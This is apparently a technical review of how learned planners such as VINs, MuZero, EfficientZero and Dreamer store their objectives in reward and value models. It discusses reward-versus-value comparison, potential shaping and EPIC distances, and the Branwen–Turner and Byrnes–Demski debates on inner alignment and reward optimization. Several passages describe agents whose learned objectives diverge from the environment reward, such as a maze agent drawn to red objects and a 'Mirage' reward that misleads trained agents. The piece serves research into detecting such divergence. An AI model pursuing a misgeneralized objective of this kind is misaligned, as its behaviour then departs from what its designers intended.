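Penalizing a planner for entering walls and blocking it from entering them can produce the same routes on small maps but different routes on large ones. If each ordinary step has a reward of -0.01 and entering a wall has a reward of -1, a planner that ignores discounting will walk around a wall when the detour adds fewer than 99 steps and go through it when the detour adds more. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) describes this failure in networks trained on grids of limited size. The paper's first design, VProp, learns an extra number for each cell that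 controls how much value can pass through it. It can therefore represent an obstacle either as a cell that blocks value or as one with a negative reward. Both fit the training maps, but the negative reward doesn't generalize to larger ones.

Their second design, MVProp, propagates only positive rewards, so blocking is the only option left. They trained all three architectures by reinforcement learning and tested them on the original 16 × 16 grids and on two larger sizes:

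| Grid | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 63.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 32 × 32 | 15.6% | 68.8% | 100% |
| 64 × 64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

The VIN scored well below the 82.5% that Tamar and colleagues reported for 16 × 16 grids, though Nardelli and colleagues say their best runs were consistent with that figure. VProp is more instructive than the VIN about learned objectives. Two networks with the same success rate on small maps can store different rewards and blocking numbers, and inspecting these would show which network is likely to fail on a larger map.

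### Constraining the transitions

To measure how well the penalties work, Ishida and Henriques trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and compared its scores for legal moves and moves into walls. In 24.6% of states, at least one move into a wall scored at least as high as a legal move. The VIN also produced false peaks in the value map, where the agent got stuck. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) adds that VINs are less robust where routes branch a lot, as they do in mazes but not in the original grids with scattered obstacles.

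They traced the problem to the ways a VIN departs from true value iteration. A VIN takes the maximum over all actions, including impossible ones. Its reward map has one number per cell, so it can penalize being in a cell but not a particular move between two cells. It applies the same filters everywhere, and its separate filters for reward and value need not describe the same movement.

Their alternative, CALVIN, separates how the agent moves from whether a move is possible:

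Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ A(s, a) Σ P(d | a) V(s + d)

P(d | a) is the probability that action a shifts the agent by d, and it is the same in every cell. A(s, a) is a prediction, between 0 and 1, of whether action a is available in cell s. When A(s, a) is close to 0 because of a wall, almost no value flows back from the other side, however large that value is. The reward R(s, a) now depends on the action and includes a learned penalty for impossible moves. The agent must also choose an explicit "done" action at the target, which ends the episode and removes the double counting seen in the corridor.

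With these changes, the share of states in which some illegal move scored at least as high as a legal one fell to 1.6%. The changed planner, which is more constrained and more readable than the other two networks tested, also had the highest success rate in fully visible mazes. It reached 99.0%, compared with 75.6% for the VIN and 91.3% for a third network that replaces the VIN's maximum with a more flexible learned unit.

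Some of the highest values in the VIN's maps lie inside walls, and Ishida and Henriques say that the VIN's reward map has no direct interpretation because all actions share it. CALVIN's value maps have low values at walls and no false peaks, and its reward maps are highest at the target once the agent has seen it.

Until the target comes into view, CALVIN gives high rewards to unexplored cells. These rewards seem to reflect the chance of finding the target there, since an unseen target must be in some unexplored cell. A researcher could instead read them as a learned preference for exploration, but the example routes were shortest paths to the target. The high rewards also disappear once the target is visible, whereas an agent that valued exploration for its own sake would presumably keep exploring.

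CALVIN's legibility comes from its training as well as its new equation. The training adds one loss for predicting how the agent moved along the example routes and another for predicting which actions the expert took. In partly visible mazes, removing the action loss lowered success from 92.2% to 84.1%, and removing the movement loss lowered it to 8.3%. Both losses use the same example routes as a VIN, but they give the transition model its own targets, while the reward still has none.

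### Learning only the reward

Another way to make the reward map readable is to hold fixed every part of the network that uses it. Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme did this in *Rover-IRL*, which applies inverse reinforcement learning to example routes to plan paths for Mars rovers. They set the transition and reward filters by hand, removed the final policy layer and trained only the network that produces the reward map. A reversed map would send the rover away from the goal, so the sign of the map has a definite meaning.

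They also replaced the maximum over actions with an average weighted toward the better ones. A maximum passes the training signal only to states along the currently best actions, while the weighted average also passes it to states along the alternatives. On 32 × 32 grids, the network with the weighted average matched the example move in 89% of cases, compared with 70–75% for the standard network. Some of the remaining mismatches were ties between equally short routes.

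For a more realistic test, Pflueger and colleagues took 9,010 patches of terrain in Jezero Crater, each 64 meters square, with routes from an existing planning tool. The network matched about 75% of the tool's moves. Its published reward maps show a single bright pixel at the goal and darker areas of terrain to avoid, including ripple patterns that the tool's routes also avoided. In one example, the tool's route runs straight, while the network steers through smoother ground around a group of rocks. Pflueger and colleagues suggest that the network may sometimes outperform its training data, whose terrain labels were coarse. The example also shows that the learned reward differs from the one used to produce the training routes, though here the difference happens to look sensible.

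*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Their claim that the network is forced to learn the reward function that produced the example behavior is therefore too strong. Fixing the filters removes the sign problem but not this ambiguity. The approach remains in use. For example, *TravSUITE* (2026) learns a map of costs and speed limits from expert drives, choosing costs under which the lowest-cost route resembles the expert's.

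### Deeper planners and recent alternatives

A VIN with K repetitions cannot plan a route much longer than K steps, and very deep networks are hard to train. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DT-VIN, which makes two main changes. The network computes a separate transition filter for each cell from the picture of the maze, so a wall can block movement directly. Training also adds losses to intermediate layers, but only to those deep enough for information to have traveled the whole route. On 100 × 100 mazes with shortest paths of 1,200 to 1,800 steps, DT-VIN succeeded 88.65% of the time, while the original VIN and two other successors never did.

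The new planner also rules out the sign reversal. It computes

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, d) [ R(s + d) + V(s + d) ]

with a single filter T for both reward and value, and a softmax keeps its weights positive. A negative weight can therefore no longer cancel a negative map. Wang and colleagues added the softmax to keep training stable, not to make the map readable: without it, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task. Some ambiguity remains. If the weights for each action sum to one, adding the same constant to every cell of the reward map raises all values equally, apart from effects at the edges. The ranking of moves doesn't change, so whether a particular cell is above or below zero still means little.

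Deac, Veličković and colleagues argue in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* that a planner relying on one predicted reward per state, like TreeQN, cannot recover when that prediction is poor. Their network, XLVIN, instead performs steps resembling value iteration on high-dimensional vectors. It learned from less data than comparable planners, but it has no reward map to inspect.

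Two papers from 2026 avoid the VIN's ambiguity by giving the planner more information about rewards or costs. Han, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Compact Bellman-Grounded Cognitive Maps for Cost-Aware Navigation*, train a planner on the known cost of each step. On grids of 1,600 cells, its routes cost about 5% more than the optimum, compared with about 45% more for a method that ignores the costs. The designers supply the objective, so there is no learned reward to discover. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) uses a learned reward map whose numbers have a defined meaning. Each number is the model's predicted probability of receiving a reward at that location, averaged over recent visits, and the planner spreads value only along transitions the agent has observed. An experimenter can check each number against how often the location actually gave a reward,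 which is not possible with an ordinary VIN's map.

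## How MuZero and Dreamer divide the objective between reward and value models

MuZero and Dreamer train their reward models directly on observed rewards, unlike a VIN's reward map. But neither agent chooses actions by predicted reward alone, because both also learn a policy and a value, which estimates the reward expected after the few steps they simulate. To find such an agent's objective, a researcher has to work out what the reward model, policy and value each contribute to a decision.

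### MuZero's three functions and three losses

MuZero, built at DeepMind, combines a tree search with three learned functions. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write them as

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state. In Atari games, the input is the last 32 video frames and the actions that led to them. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f outputs a policy prior and a value for a latent state. The superscripts count imagined steps, so looking three moves ahead uses h once and g three times. Training does not require the latent states to resemble the real board or screen, which is the idea behind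 value equivalence.

For training, the algorithm takes a stretch of recorded play and runs g along the next five actions that the agent actually took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

loss = Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ]

plus a small penalty on large weights. The reward target u is the environment reward for that step. The policy target π is the share of its visits that the tree search gave to each action. For Atari, the value target is

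zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

where ν is the value that the search estimated ten steps later. The learned value therefore trains on ten real rewards plus one of the agent's own earlier estimates.

Board games are different because they give no reward until the end. For Go, chess and shogi, Schrittwieser and colleagues drop the reward loss and use the final result as the value target. A MuZero agent trained on chess therefore has an untrained reward output, which would reveal nothing about the agent's objective.

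In Atari, the reward output is meaningful but must be decoded. The network assigns a probability to each of the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300, on a scale that compresses large rewards. An experimenter can recover the predicted reward by taking the probability-weighted average of these numbers and then reversing the compression.

### How the search picks a move

As Schrittwieser explains in *MuZero Intuition* (2020), the search scores each action by adding up its predicted reward, the discounted value of the state it leads to, and a bonus based on the policy prior. The full rule picks the action with the highest

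Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a)) × [ c₁ + log((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂) ]

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a in state s, and ΣN is the sum of these counts over all actions in that state. Q is the average return the search has found so far after taking that action, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and P is the policy prior. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the bracket stays close to 1.25 in a normal-sized search.

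Suppose the search has tried action A eight times and action B twice. A has a Q of 0.6 and a prior of 0.7, while B has a Q of 0.5 and a prior of 0.3. Each action's score is its Q plus an exploration bonus, which gives 0.6 + 0.31 = 0.91 for A and 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.90 for B, so the search tries A again. If neither Q changes, A's bonus then falls to 0.29 and B's rises to 0.41, so the next simulation tries B.

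Each simulation follows this rule down the tree until it reaches a state it has not yet explored. There it applies g and f once, adds the new state to the tree and sends the result back along the path. For a path of length l, the estimate that reaches the state at step k is

Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

In the backup step, the search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the learned value at its end, which estimates all later reward. It averages these estimates into Q for every action on the path. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, the agent chooses an action based on how often the search tried each one.

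MuZero's policy prior makes it harder to infer the objective from the reward and value models. It assigns probabilities to actions directly, without evaluating their results, and its influence on the search fades only as visits accumulate. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so a search of 50 simulations may never try an action with a very low prior, even if the reward model predicts a high reward for it.

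### What EfficientZero's value prefix hides

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, adapted MuZero to learn from about two hours of play per game. Their agent, EfficientZero, doesn't predict the reward of each step separately. It predicts the value prefix, which is the discounted sum of rewards along the path so far:

value prefix = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads the sequence of latent states and outputs this sum. The search needs only the sum, because the backup would add the individual rewards together anyway.

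Their reason is that the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict even when the total is easy. In the game Pong, a player who doesn't move will clearly miss an approaching ball, but it is hard to tell on which frame the point will be lost. Suppose the loss comes on the third, fourth or fifth step with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Ignoring discounting, the best predictions for the running total after each of the five steps are 0, 0, −0.3, −0.7 and −1. The final total is certain, even though the rewards on the last three steps are not.

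To test the idea, Ye and colleagues collected 100,000 steps of Pong with a half-trained agent and trained both kinds of predictor on the same data. Predicting each reward directly gave a lower error on the training data, but predicting the value prefix gave a much lower error on held-out data after five imagined steps. The value prefix also raised the agent's mean score over 26 Atari games from 1.48 to 1.94, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester.

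The agent no longer has a separate number for each step's reward, which makes its objective harder to study. Subtracting each prefix from the next and undoing the discount gives an implied reward, but in the Pong example this would be −0.3, −0.4 and −0.3 for the last three steps, while the game gives −1 once and 0 otherwise. A step-by-step comparison would find three errors even though the predicted total is right. Because the LSTM reads the whole sequence, the same action in the same latent state may also get a different implied reward depending on what came before. An experimenter can avoid most of this by predicting a prefix of length one from a real observation, and should compare totals for anything longer.

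In another respect, EfficientZero is easier to inspect than MuZero. Its training includes a consistency loss, which pulls each predicted latent state toward the one the network computes from the actual next observation. Ye and colleagues trained a decoder to turn latent states back into pictures. When EfficientZero was trained without this loss, the decoder could reconstruct the current screen but not the predicted ones. With the loss, it recovered the basic contents of both, so a researcher can see roughly what situation a predicted reward refers to.

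*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to robot control and changes how the value model is trained. For recent data, and early in training when the model is still poor, the value target uses observed rewards. Otherwise, the target is the average of the estimates from a new tree search, which uses predicted rewards and learned values but no observed rewards, so an error in the reward model can spread into the learned value. This can also happen in MuZero through the search estimate ν, but the first ten rewards in its value target are always observed.

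### How Dreamer learns from imagined play

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model. *DreamTest* (2026) describes its two components as a recurrent hidden state that carries information forward and a random latent state that captures uncertainty. During training, one network infers the latent state from the observation, while another learns to predict it without the observation. Only the second network is available when the agent imagines the future.

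*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) lists three outputs that DreamerV3 computes from this combined state: a predicted reward, a prediction of whether the episode will continue, and a reconstructed image. The decoder that reconstructs the image lets a researcher view an imagined scene next to the reward the agent predicts for it.

The policy, which researchers call the actor, learns with the help of a value network called the critic. In the account that Burchi and Timofte (2024) give in *MuDreamer*, the actor and critic learn purely from imagined sequences. Training starts from a latent state in recorded play and runs the model forward for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The critic then learns to predict

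Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γcₜ₊₁ [ (1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁ ]

Here r is the predicted reward, c is the prediction of whether the episode continues, and v is the critic's estimate of the return. At the end of the 15 steps, R is the critic's estimate. λ, which Burchi and Timofte set to 0.95, controls how much weight the target puts on later rewards rather than on the critic's early estimates. The actor learns to favor actions whose return exceeds the critic's estimate.

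This formula contains no observed rewards. Dreamer uses observed rewards to train the reward predictor, uses the predicted rewards to train the critic, and uses both the predictor and the critic to train the actor. MuZero trains its learned value directly on observed rewards. If both agents have often received a certain reward but their reward models still fail to predict it, as happens in trained Dreamer agents, Dreamer's critic cannot learn about that reward, whereas MuZero's value can still learn about it from the recorded returns.

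### Agents that plan when they act

Dreamer is a background planner, so it uses its reward predictor and critic only during training. The trained agent samples each action from the actor, so it is an optimizer at run time only if the actor network has itself learned to search.

PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, plans when it acts. It has a similar world model but, as Burchi and Timofte explain, uses model predictive control instead of Dreamer's actor and critic. It searches for a sequence of actions that scores well in the model, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new situation. PlaNet has no learned value model, so a sequence's score is the sum of its predicted rewards up to a fixed horizon. Of these agents, PlaNet puts the largest share of its objective in the reward model. The drawback is that rewards beyond the horizon don't affect its choice.

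TD-MPC removes this limitation by adding a learned value at the end of each sequence, as MuZero does. Wang and colleagues say it plans over a short horizon and uses the value to estimate long-term returns. TD-MPC samples whole sequences of continuous actions, such as motor commands, whereas MuZero builds a tree of separate moves. Both meet the definition of an optimizer when they run, if the search program counts as part of the system.

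| Agent | Searches before acting? | What determines the action |
|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Yes | Predicted rewards up to the horizon |
| TD-MPC | Yes | Predicted rewards, then a learned value |
| MuZero in Atari | Yes | Predicted rewards, then a learned value, with a policy prior guiding the search |
| MuZero in board games | Yes | Learned value, with a policy prior guiding the search |
| EfficientZero | Yes | Predicted sum of rewards, then a learned value, with a policy prior guiding the search |
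| Dreamer | No | The trained actor |

Unlike Dreamer, WebDreamer, an agent that operates websites, plans when it acts. The version that *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tests considers three candidate actions and uses a language model as its world model to predict three futures for each. The same language model then grades every future ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the action with the highest average. It searches over options using an explicit objective, but that objective is a language model's judgment in response to a written prompt. WebDreamer has no reward model fitted to environment rewards, so it doesn't allow the comparison between learned and actual rewards that makes MuZero and Dreamer useful.

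### Dreamer 4 and other successors

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of one-hour test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%.

Training has three phases. A large transformer first learns to predict video from past frames and actions. It then learns to imitate the human players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting a material or crafting a tool. Hafner and colleagues derived these rewards from events recorded in the data and gave one only when the player completed the task. In the last phase, the policy learns from imagined sequences to increase the predicted reward.

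Dreamer 3 keeps collecting new experience as it learns, so if its policy pursues a reward that doesn't exist, the reward model can be corrected using the true result. Dreamer 4 has no such correction, so a false reward in its model would stay there throughout training, and the policy would learn to pursue it. A penalty for straying from a policy that imitates people is a partial safeguard. It keeps the agent near situations covered by the reward model's data, but it also means that the learned reward isn't the only source of the agent's behavior. A researcher who tried to infer the objective from the agent's actions would recover a mixture of the task reward and the habits of human players.

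The policy's training rule separates it further from the learned reward, because the rule uses only whether an imagined return was above or below the value network's prediction, not by how much. Suppose one action returns 1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, while another returns −1 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. The averages are −0.1 and 0.1, so the second action is better. If the policy currently picks them equally often, the expected return is 0. The first action beats this 90% of the time and the second only 10% of the time, so training pushes the policy toward the worse action. Dreamer 4's rewards are 0 or 1, which limits how skewed the returns can be, but the example shows that training a policy on a learned reward doesn't guarantee that it maximizes the expected total.

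The design addresses one objection from the debate over module labels, that preferences might leak into the world model. The part of the transformer that predicts future frames cannot read the tokens that specify the current task. Hafner and colleagues also train this part on a uniform sample of the recordings, not on the half of the data chosen for showing completed tasks, so that its predictions don't become too optimistic. A world model trained mostly on successes could learn that things tend to turn out well, and an agent using it would then look as if it had the wrong objective.

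MuDreamer, by Burchi and Timofte, is a hybrid of Dreamer and MuZero. It shapes its latent state by learning to predict rewards, values and past actions instead of reconstructing images. As a result, it learns two values, one in the world model, trained on observed rewards, and one in the critic, trained on imagined rewards. If the two differ for a familiar state, the reward model could be at fault, so comparing them gives researchers an easy but inconclusive check. The difference could also come from the world model or from recordings of an older policy.

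Hauri and Zenke's Dreamer-CDP also removes image reconstruction and instead learns to predict a representation of the next observation. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, it scored 16.2%, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3. Its score fell to 12.7% when Hauri and Zenke stopped the reward predictor's errors from adjusting the rest of the network. Reward prediction therefore also helps determine which features of a situation the latent state records. Swapping in a different reward model after training would leave those features in place, along with any bias toward what mattered for the original reward.

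*DreamTest* uses a learned world model of the same kind to predict whether a trained agent will fail in a given environment, so researchers can search for failures without running the real environment each time. This could help find situations where a planning agent misbehaves, but it does not identify which objective caused the failure.

### Which part holds the objective

Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the discount factor is γ = 0.997, as in MuZero's Atari experiments. The return is 1 / (1 − 0.997), or about 333. If every prediction is exact, a search path of five steps gets

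1 + 0.997 + 0.997² + 0.997³ + 0.997⁴ ≈ 4.97

from the reward model and 0.997⁵ × 333 ≈ 328 from the learned value. The reward model supplies about 1.5% of the total.

Longer paths make little difference. Each simulation adds only one state to the tree, so 50 simulations can produce a path of at most 50 steps. On a path that long, predicted rewards would make up only 14% of the total. They would reach half at about 231 steps. Dreamer's critic also supplies most of the total during training. The 15 imagined rewards would make up 4.4% of the total if Dreamer simply added them up, and the weighting with λ = 0.95 lowers this to about 3.2%.

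The search compares options, so a small share of the total can still decide between them. If two paths lead to equally good states but one collects an extra point on the way, the difference comes entirely from the reward model. If one path leads to a region that gives 1.05 per step from then on, the learned value accounts for a difference of about 16 points. The value is so much larger than a single reward that overestimating it by 0.4% at the end of one path outweighs a point of predicted reward on another.

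The learned value depends on the environment reward because it trains on observed rewards. In the constant-reward game, ten real rewards make up only about 3% of each value target, and the agent's own estimate makes up the rest. But any error shrinks by about 3% each time the estimates feed back into the targets, so with repeated training the value converges to 333. Training corrects the value only in states that appear in the data, so in unfamiliar states it may generalize differently from the reward model.

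The maze agent that trained on red doors could therefore have two conflicting objectives. Its reward model might correctly predict a reward for entering a door of any color, while its value model assigns higher value to states near anything red. Far from any door, the learned value would lead the agent toward red objects. Once its search could reach a blue door, the predicted reward might determine its choice instead.

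The objective is therefore found in different parts of different agents. In PlaNet, it is in the reward model and the planning horizon. In MuZero, it is in the learned value for board games, and in the reward model and value together for Atari, with the prior limiting which actions the search considers. In Dreamer, the learned reward and value guide only the actor's training.

### Branwen and Turner on AlphaZero

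The same division is central to a dispute between the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that seek reward. It defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner later added a note that the post covers only model-free methods such as PPO. Branwen complained that this excludes planning systems, which he considers the most important, and the two argued about AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor.

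Turner maintained that AlphaZero doesn't optimize reward either. Its network learns to evaluate positions from the results of past games, and its search improves on those evaluations. In his view, this doesn't show that the whole system is aimed at the reward signal. It may instead be aimed at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He agreed that a system would optimize reward if most of its optimizing power came from searching directly on the reward, but denied that AlphaZero works that way.

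Branwen replied that the search corrects the network. If the search expands the tree far enough, it reaches the ends of games, where the true result replaces the network's estimate. He compared the network to a cache, which stores approximate results to save time and doesn't change what the program computes. He also pointed out that Go programs give up territory to make the win safer when they are ahead and take big risks when they are behind, as one would expect if they maximize the chance of winning rather than the margin or the number of captures.

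The playing style is good evidence that capturing pieces isn't the objective, but it doesn't show that the search is responsible. AlphaZero's value network also trained on wins and losses, so it could produce the same style by itself. The argument about the search is stronger. It relies on Schrittwieser and colleagues' report that when AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the result from a simulator that implements the rules.

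Suppose somebody reverses the simulator's results after training, so that losing counts as a win. Near the end of a game, AlphaZero's search would reach many final positions, and their reversed results would lead it to choose moves that lose under the original rules. In the opening of a Go game, 800 simulations would rarely reach the end, so the network's old evaluations would still lead it toward positions that used to win. By Turner's definition, AlphaZero would behave like a reward optimizer in the endgame but not in the opening.

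Branwen could correctly answer that a large enough search would follow the new reward from the first move. More search therefore always moves AlphaZero closer to optimizing reward. But no computer could run a search that large for Go, so Turner is right about most of AlphaZero's actual decisions.

MuZero's search never receives a true result, so Branwen's argument doesn't apply to it. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the search treats the end of a game like any other state and always uses the network's value. If somebody reversed the rules, MuZero would play as before until it was retrained. In board games, where MuZero applies no discount and has no trained reward model, every estimate comes from the learned value, however deep the search goes. In Atari, discounting makes the value matter less on very long paths, so an unlimited search would optimize the learned reward in the learned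 world model. It would optimize the environment reward only if the reward model and the world model were both accurate.

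## Theory of comparing a learned reward with the environment reward

A difference between a number inside a planning agent and the environment reward does not necessarily mean that the agent's objective is wrong. The number may be a value rather than a reward, and even two quite different reward functions can make the same behavior best. Steven Byrnes and Abram Demski, two AI safety researchers, addressed the first problem in a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum.

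### Rewards and values are different kinds of function

Byrnes described a possible future AI with a learned world model, a learned value function and a planner. He defined its inner alignment problem as the risk that the value function differs from the reward function, and added that the two were bound to differ because they take different inputs. Demski replied that nobody should want them to be equal, since a value also includes later rewards.

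Demski's example was an agent rewarded for being high up. Near the top of a slide, its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. Suppose the reward at each step is the agent's height in meters and γ = 0.9. At the top of a 3-meter slide, the agent gets 3 now and nothing afterward, so the value is 3. On a 1-meter ledge where it can stay forever, it gets 1 at every step, so the value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that valued the slide more than the ledge would be mistaken, even though its values would look more like the rewards.

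Byrnes suggested that a planner that imagines the whole future might need a value function that copies the reward function. Demski answered that such a planner could add up the rewards and would not need a value function. PlaNet works this way up to its horizon. By Demski's criterion, a learned value function is correct if it solves the Bellman equation for the given reward function and world model or, ideally, for the reward function and the actual world. Byrnes agreed and changed his definition to compare the value function with the sum of rewards.

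The criterion leads to a practical test. For a step from state s to state s′, the experimenter computes

δ = R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here R also depends on the next state, as in most work on comparing rewards. If V is correct for a policy, δ averages zero in every state when the agent follows that policy. If V is correct for the best policy, δ averages zero for the best actions and less than zero for the others.

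The choice of policy matters because a low learned value may accurately estimate how badly the agent plays. Small errors also accumulate. If δ averages 0.01 in every state, V is wrong by 0.01 / (1 − γ), or about 3.3 at the discount factor MuZero uses in Atari.

The experimenter can run the test with either reward. If the learned value passes with the agent's learned reward but fails with the environment reward, using real transitions both times, then the value function is correctly adding up the wrong rewards. This points to an error in the reward model.

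### Different rewards that make the same behavior best

Comparing a learned reward with the environment reward at least compares two functions of the same kind. But Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that many different reward functions have the same best policies. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward R with

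R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. The agent receives a discounted bonus for arriving in a state and pays the bonus back when it leaves.

Suppose an agent moves from A to B and from B to a goal, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 5 in B and 0 elsewhere.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
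| Move from B to the goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Return from A | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, whatever the agent does next, so it cannot change which action is best, even though the shaped rewards alone might suggest that the agent wants to be in B and dislikes the goal. Suppose the agent can also wait in B, with a true reward of 0 and a shaped reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Under the true reward, leaving B at once is worth 1 and waiting one step first is worth 0.9. Under the shaped reward, these become −4 and −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1. Leaving at once is better by 0.1 in both cases.

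The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, because the agent never leaves that state and so the bonus for entering it is never subtracted. Otherwise the formula could turn a correct reward into a dangerous one. In the column of cells from the introduction, a potential of about 2.22 at the top exit would add 0.9 × 2.22 ≈ 2 to the reward for entering it, which is the same error that sent the agent the wrong way.

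Ng and colleagues also showed that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A researcher who knows the environment can sometimes rule this out.

Their result covers planners that count all future rewards, and many real planners don't. If a planner adds up predicted rewards for only H steps, no later term cancels the last shaping bonus, so shaping changes its score for a route by γᴴΦ(s_H) minus a constant, where s_H is the last state it predicts. Under the true reward, a planner in B that looks one step ahead would leave, because leaving gives 1 and waiting gives 0. Under the shaped reward, leaving gives −4 and waiting gives −0.5, so the planner waits at every step.

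MuZero avoids this if its learned value matches its learned reward. Under the shaped reward, the correct value of B is −4, so waiting is worth −4.1 and leaving is worth −4, so the planner leaves. But if its reward model somehow had the shaped rewards while its value model had the true value of B, which is 1, waiting would be worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. The agent would again wait forever and never reach the goal, even though the reward model would be correct for the shaped reward and the value model for the true reward. When a planner stops early and adds a value, its reward and value models therefore have to be judged together.

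### Which agents the ambiguity affects

In practice, MuZero and Dreamer are unlikely to learn shaped rewards for familiar situations, because they train their reward models on the rewards the environment returned. In the chain, a model that predicted 4.5 and −4 would have large errors, because the targets are 0 and 1. If a reward model trained this way differs from the environment reward in states that were common in training, the difference is a real mistake, and subtracting one reward from the other is a fair way to find it.

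Training gives the reward model no target in unfamiliar states. If the learned reward differs from the environment reward there, the difference might be harmless shaping, though nothing in the training makes this likely, or it might be the error that misleads the agent. We can't tell which from the size of the difference alone.

A VIN's reward map has the problem everywhere, because training usually gives it no targets. The network also has a simple way to store a shaped reward. If its reward filter has extra weights of 0.9c on the cell the agent enters and −c on the cell it leaves, the filter adds a shaping term whose potential is c times the map. Applying the filter to the map removes the sign reversal described earlier, but not this term. Rewards that inverse reinforcement learning infers from behavior have the same ambiguity.

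### Measuring distance without counting harmless differences

For these cases, a researcher needs a distance between reward functions that ignores changes with no effect on behavior. Plain numerical distance is unsuitable, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward function by a million makes it numerically distant from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

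Another option is to train a new agent on the learned reward and measure its score on the true one. This takes a lot of compute, and a low score could result from poor training rather than a flawed reward. A high score can also hide errors in the learned reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favorite.

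Gleave and colleagues' own distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The first two terms in the average estimate the potentials of s′ and s from the typical rewards for leaving those states, and cancel the potentials out. In the chain, suppose all three states are equally likely to be drawn and every other move has a true reward of 0. Then the true and shaped rewards both become 0.2 for the move to B and 0.57 for the move to the goal.

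EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that if S and S′ have different distributions, the standard form contains the extra term γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)]. This term is the same for every move, so it doesn't affect the correlation. With patchy data, however, an experimenter may have to average over different next states for different moves. The term then varies between moves and does affect the correlation.

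The choice of sample matters more. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a task in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Measured on moves from a random policy, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a reward model fitted to labeled examples. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while agents trained on the fitted model scored −5.5. When the sample mixed random and expert play, and so covered more of the maze, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. Mirage illustrates why being good on average may not be enough, a concern Demski raised later in the forum discussion when he suggested that an aligned value function should be one whose predictions are never catastrophically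 wrong.

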